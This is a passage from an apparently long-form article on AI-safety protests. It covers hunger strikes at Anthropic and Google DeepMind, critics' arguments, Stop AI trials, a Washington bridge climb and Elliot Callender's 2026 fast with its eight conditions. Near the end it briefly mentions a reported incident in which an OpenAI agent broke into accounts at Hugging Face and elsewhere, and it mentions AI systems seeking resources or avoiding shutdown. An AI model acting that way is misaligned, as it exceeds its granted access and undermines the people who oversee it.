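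Samin thought a hunger strike could be powerful if the demand was just, the striker had supporters and a good strategy, and the target would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He did not believe an AI company would give up its main work because a few outsiders had stopped eating. He was surely right about Reichstadter's larger demands, but his argument is less convincing about the meeting with Amodei, which Anthropic could easily have granted to a single outsider.

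Samin also thought a hunger strike could put pressure on someone only if the public saw its cause as legitimate, and that most people did not yet see stopping AI that way. Someone who hears that a man is starving himself over AI learns that he is very frightened, but does not learn that many scientists share his fear, or why. Samin expected the fast to make these views even more marginal.

Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter rather than to him, since he was asking Google DeepMind only for a conditional pause. He also cited press interest, including two Business Insider articles and three interviews he had given in the previous 24 hours. Others argued that attention was valuable in itself, because people needed to be able to discuss extinction from AI without sounding mad. Samin answered that crackpots get attention too. He wanted campaigners to rely on having sound arguments,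 which he thought set them apart from crackpots.

Another critic, who had spoken to Trazzi in person before the London fast, argued that a company can simply wait out a hunger striker who is not willing to die. If a striker is willing and does die, the movement loses someone useful and the company still has no good reason to change course. Trazzi answered that his example might bring in other people, and it did bring in Sheremet. But Sheremet had set himself a time limit, so he was not threatening to die either. Inspiring others to fast also exposes them to danger, as it did with Trazzi, who joined because of Reichstadter and fainted within a week.

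The objection is stronger against a hunger strike meant as a threat than against one meant to show that the striker is serious. Trazzi reported conversations with sympathetic Google DeepMind employees, and one sceptic said that this was already more than he had expected. Samin doubted that it would matter much, saying that some people at the company already thought extinction very likely and worked there anyway.

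### What the evidence on protest could settle

A similar argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. One commenter said a hunger strike could either coerce a company or win attention. He ruled out coercion and thought hardly anyone would notice except people who already agreed. In his view, the remaining effects were the harm to Reichstadter and the risk that others would copy the strike for the same attention, so he reported the post to the moderators.

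Another user had reviewed the research on large non-violent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work. He thought people on the forum were much too quick to dismiss protest in general. But he said he was very uncertain about hunger strikes, because they differ so much from mass marches that the research might not apply to them.

That conclusion seems right, because a large march shows politicians how many people care about an issue, while a lone hunger striker can only show the strength of his own concern. Research on marches is a reason not to laugh at Reichstadter, but it is little help in judging whether he should have stopped eating.

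### How the predictions held up

Samin was right about Anthropic, which made no concession during the strike. Those who doubted the threat were also right, since Reichstadter stopped without getting his meeting. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes him as saying he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". This is more specific than the reason he gave at the time, a change of tactics, but both may be true.

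The prediction that almost nobody outside the movement would notice was wrong. Local newspapers, Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism covered the strike at the time, and Trazzi says that The Telegraph and Sky News covered the one in London. Almost five months after Reichstadter ended his strike, Morgan opened a long article about resistance to AI with his first day on Howard Street. Many of these reports explained Reichstadter's fears and quoted Amodei's own estimates of the risk, so the fast got some of the argument into print. Samin had said he would somewhat change his mind if a report with a good message went viral in the United States, but none seems to have done so.

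The attention also did little for Stop AI. Journalists had become interested in Reichstadter's extreme actions, but much less in the organisation that agreed with him. In 2026 the group held a press conference on the steps of San Francisco's City Hall, with Reichstadter among the speakers. About 20 members came, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend. It called him arguably the best-known activist affiliated with the group, although he had left or been removed the year before.

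Trazzi was right that one hunger striker can bring in others. He and Sheremet joined within a week, and Samuel Shadrach was fasting in front of a webcam by the middle of the month. But only three people joined, and each had stopped or planned to stop without winning anything.

In September Trazzi had offered to discuss the results with Samin again at the end of the year. In January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary about the London hunger strike and presented it as his follow-up. He judged the strike favourably, citing the press coverage and the support from inside Google DeepMind. He had been confident of this result while he was still fasting, so his verdict is not surprising. The film is a useful record of what he thinks the protest achieved, but neither press coverage nor private sympathy amounts to a change in what the company was doing.

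Reichstadter seems to judge his protests by a different standard. When Democracy Now! asked him in May 2026 whether a later protest had been a success, he said that "even just trying to do it is the success". He added that it had inspired people and that hundreds had written to him. Samin had suspected in 2025 that Reichstadter was fasting mainly because it felt like the proper thing to do, and meant this as a criticism. Reichstadter would probably accept the description and see nothing wrong with it, but a brave and sincere protest can still fail to reduce the danger.

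### Back to OpenAI, and to court

Two months after his fast, Reichstadter returned to OpenAI. A judge had barred him from the company's premises after his earlier arrest, but he announced on X that he would keep protesting there. Police arrested him on 4 December 2025 for allegedly violating the order, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. He was still being held without bond in the county jail the next day.

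His trial over the blockades was also due to start that Friday, but the court postponed it to 29 January 2026. He faced trespassing and other misdemeanour charges alongside Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. They admitted blocking the doors and wanted a jury to hear why. In November, a member of their defence team had served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. Reichstadter told reporters that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason for the subpoena. A judge quashed it in December.

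Kaufmyn was tried alone and was the first member of Stop AI to face a jury in the city. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence the group had hoped to use since 2024. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness. The jury found her guilty on all four counts, which the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) lists as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge later dismissed the first of these because of free speech concerns.

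Two facts made a necessity defence harder to argue. OpenAI's offices were closed on the Saturday of the blockade, so chaining the doors could hardly have delayed its work much. Police had also told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement.

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said of the verdict in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). She said the group was turning its attention from the companies to City Hall because it was legislators who needed to stop the companies. Her conviction does not decide Reichstadter's case, but another jury would hear about the same chained door, and he can no longer expect explaining the danger to be enough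 for an acquittal.

### Five days on a bridge

At the end of April 2026, Reichstadter travelled to Washington for an event on Capitol Hill about the dangers of AI, where Senator Bernie Sanders called for cooperation with China. On 1 May he climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge, which he had also climbed in a 2022 protest over abortion. He told Washingtonian (*DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!*, 2026) that he had not planned the climb and that "something in my heart" had moved him to go up.

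Reichstadter wanted this protest to end the American war in Iran, remove the Trump administration from power and warn people that AI might soon reach a point of no return. He took off his shoes for a better grip near the top of the 168-foot arch, pitched a small tent and unfurled a black banner with no words on it. He lived mostly on dried cranberries and pretzels until heavy rain and wind drove him down on the morning of 6 May.

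His five days on a bridge made him better known than his 30 days without food had. *Washingtonian* describes him as one of the most surreal viral figures the city had seen in recent memory. A closed bridge is harder to ignore than a man with a chalkboard. But much of the attention went to the war, and the headline of the Associated Press' *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge* (2026) named both AI and Iran. His banner was blank, so people below could not learn about either issue from it.

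Police first charged him with obstruction, unlawful entry and failure to obey an officer. A few days later, he told Democracy Now! that he faced a federal charge of unlawful entry and a local charge of failure to obey. He had a hearing in Washington on 11 June and was under an order to stay at least 100 yards from the bridge.

The climb also made him miss a court date in San Francisco on 5 May over his AI protests, he told *Washingtonian*. The court issued warrants, and he said he would deal with them that week. No news outlet appears to have reported the outcome of either case, and as far as is publicly known, the charges in both cities are unresolved.

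Reichstadter had said he would move to the Washington area and organise "actual mass action", but in November 2026 he was back outside Anthropic, where he had sat mostly by himself in September 2025. Protesters blockaded the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading on the stock market, and he gave a speech there. Police arrested some of the demonstrators (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

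### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Four days after the blockade, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another hunger strike at Anthropic. He was protesting recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI and each generation speeds up the next. He had good reason to focus on RSI because, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), Anthropic had said in a filing before its shares went on sale that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against it.

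Callender published eight conditions and said he would stop if any one was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes them all.

| What would end the fast | Who or what decides it |
|---|---|
| A warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every Anthropic product | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
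| Ratification of a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States | Governments |
| Something else becomes a better use of his time, such as finding ways to improve human cognition | Callender |
| A credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
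| A collapse of civil infrastructure that lasts more than 72 hours | Events |
| His health falls below limits he has set | His health |

The second condition is close to what Reichstadter demanded in 2025, but adds a percentage. The strikes differ mainly in how they could end. Reichstadter announced no way to stop short of winning a concession, so when his body began to fail he had to go back on what he had said. Callender can stop for his health, or because he has found something better to do, without breaking his word. This makes his strike safer and more honest than an open-ended one. Anthropic can also infer from these terms that he will probably leave if it does nothing.

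Even the easiest of his conditions, a warning on the company's products, would be harder for Anthropic to accept than the meeting Reichstadter wanted, because every customer would see it. Anthropic has already told investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity, but a company can disclose things in a prospectus that it would never put on its products.

The warning does address one of Samin's objections, that a fast may not explain why AI is dangerous, because this fast would end with Anthropic explaining it. Callender wants the warning to explain why gathering resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. It would also have to cover how long researchers have discussed human extinction, and describe an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere.

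A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender at a table set with empty plates. He said he could fast for 40 days or more, which he thought would be "bad press for Anthropic" (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). If Anthropic agreed to the warning, he planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

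Both Davis and TechSpot mentioned Reichstadter's strike. Callender does not appear to have named him as an inspiration, though he chose the same company and the same kind of numbered sign. Callender had also protested against Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026, so he may have come up with the idea independently. Accounts again differed on the day count. Two articles published on 27 November put Callender on his third day, but according to his own posts it was his fifth.

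Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that the fast reached its tenth day on 2 December. Pho notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. The 2025 dispute explains part of that gap, because Samin and the other critics thought drastic measures of this kind would fail, though they were no less frightened than Reichstadter.
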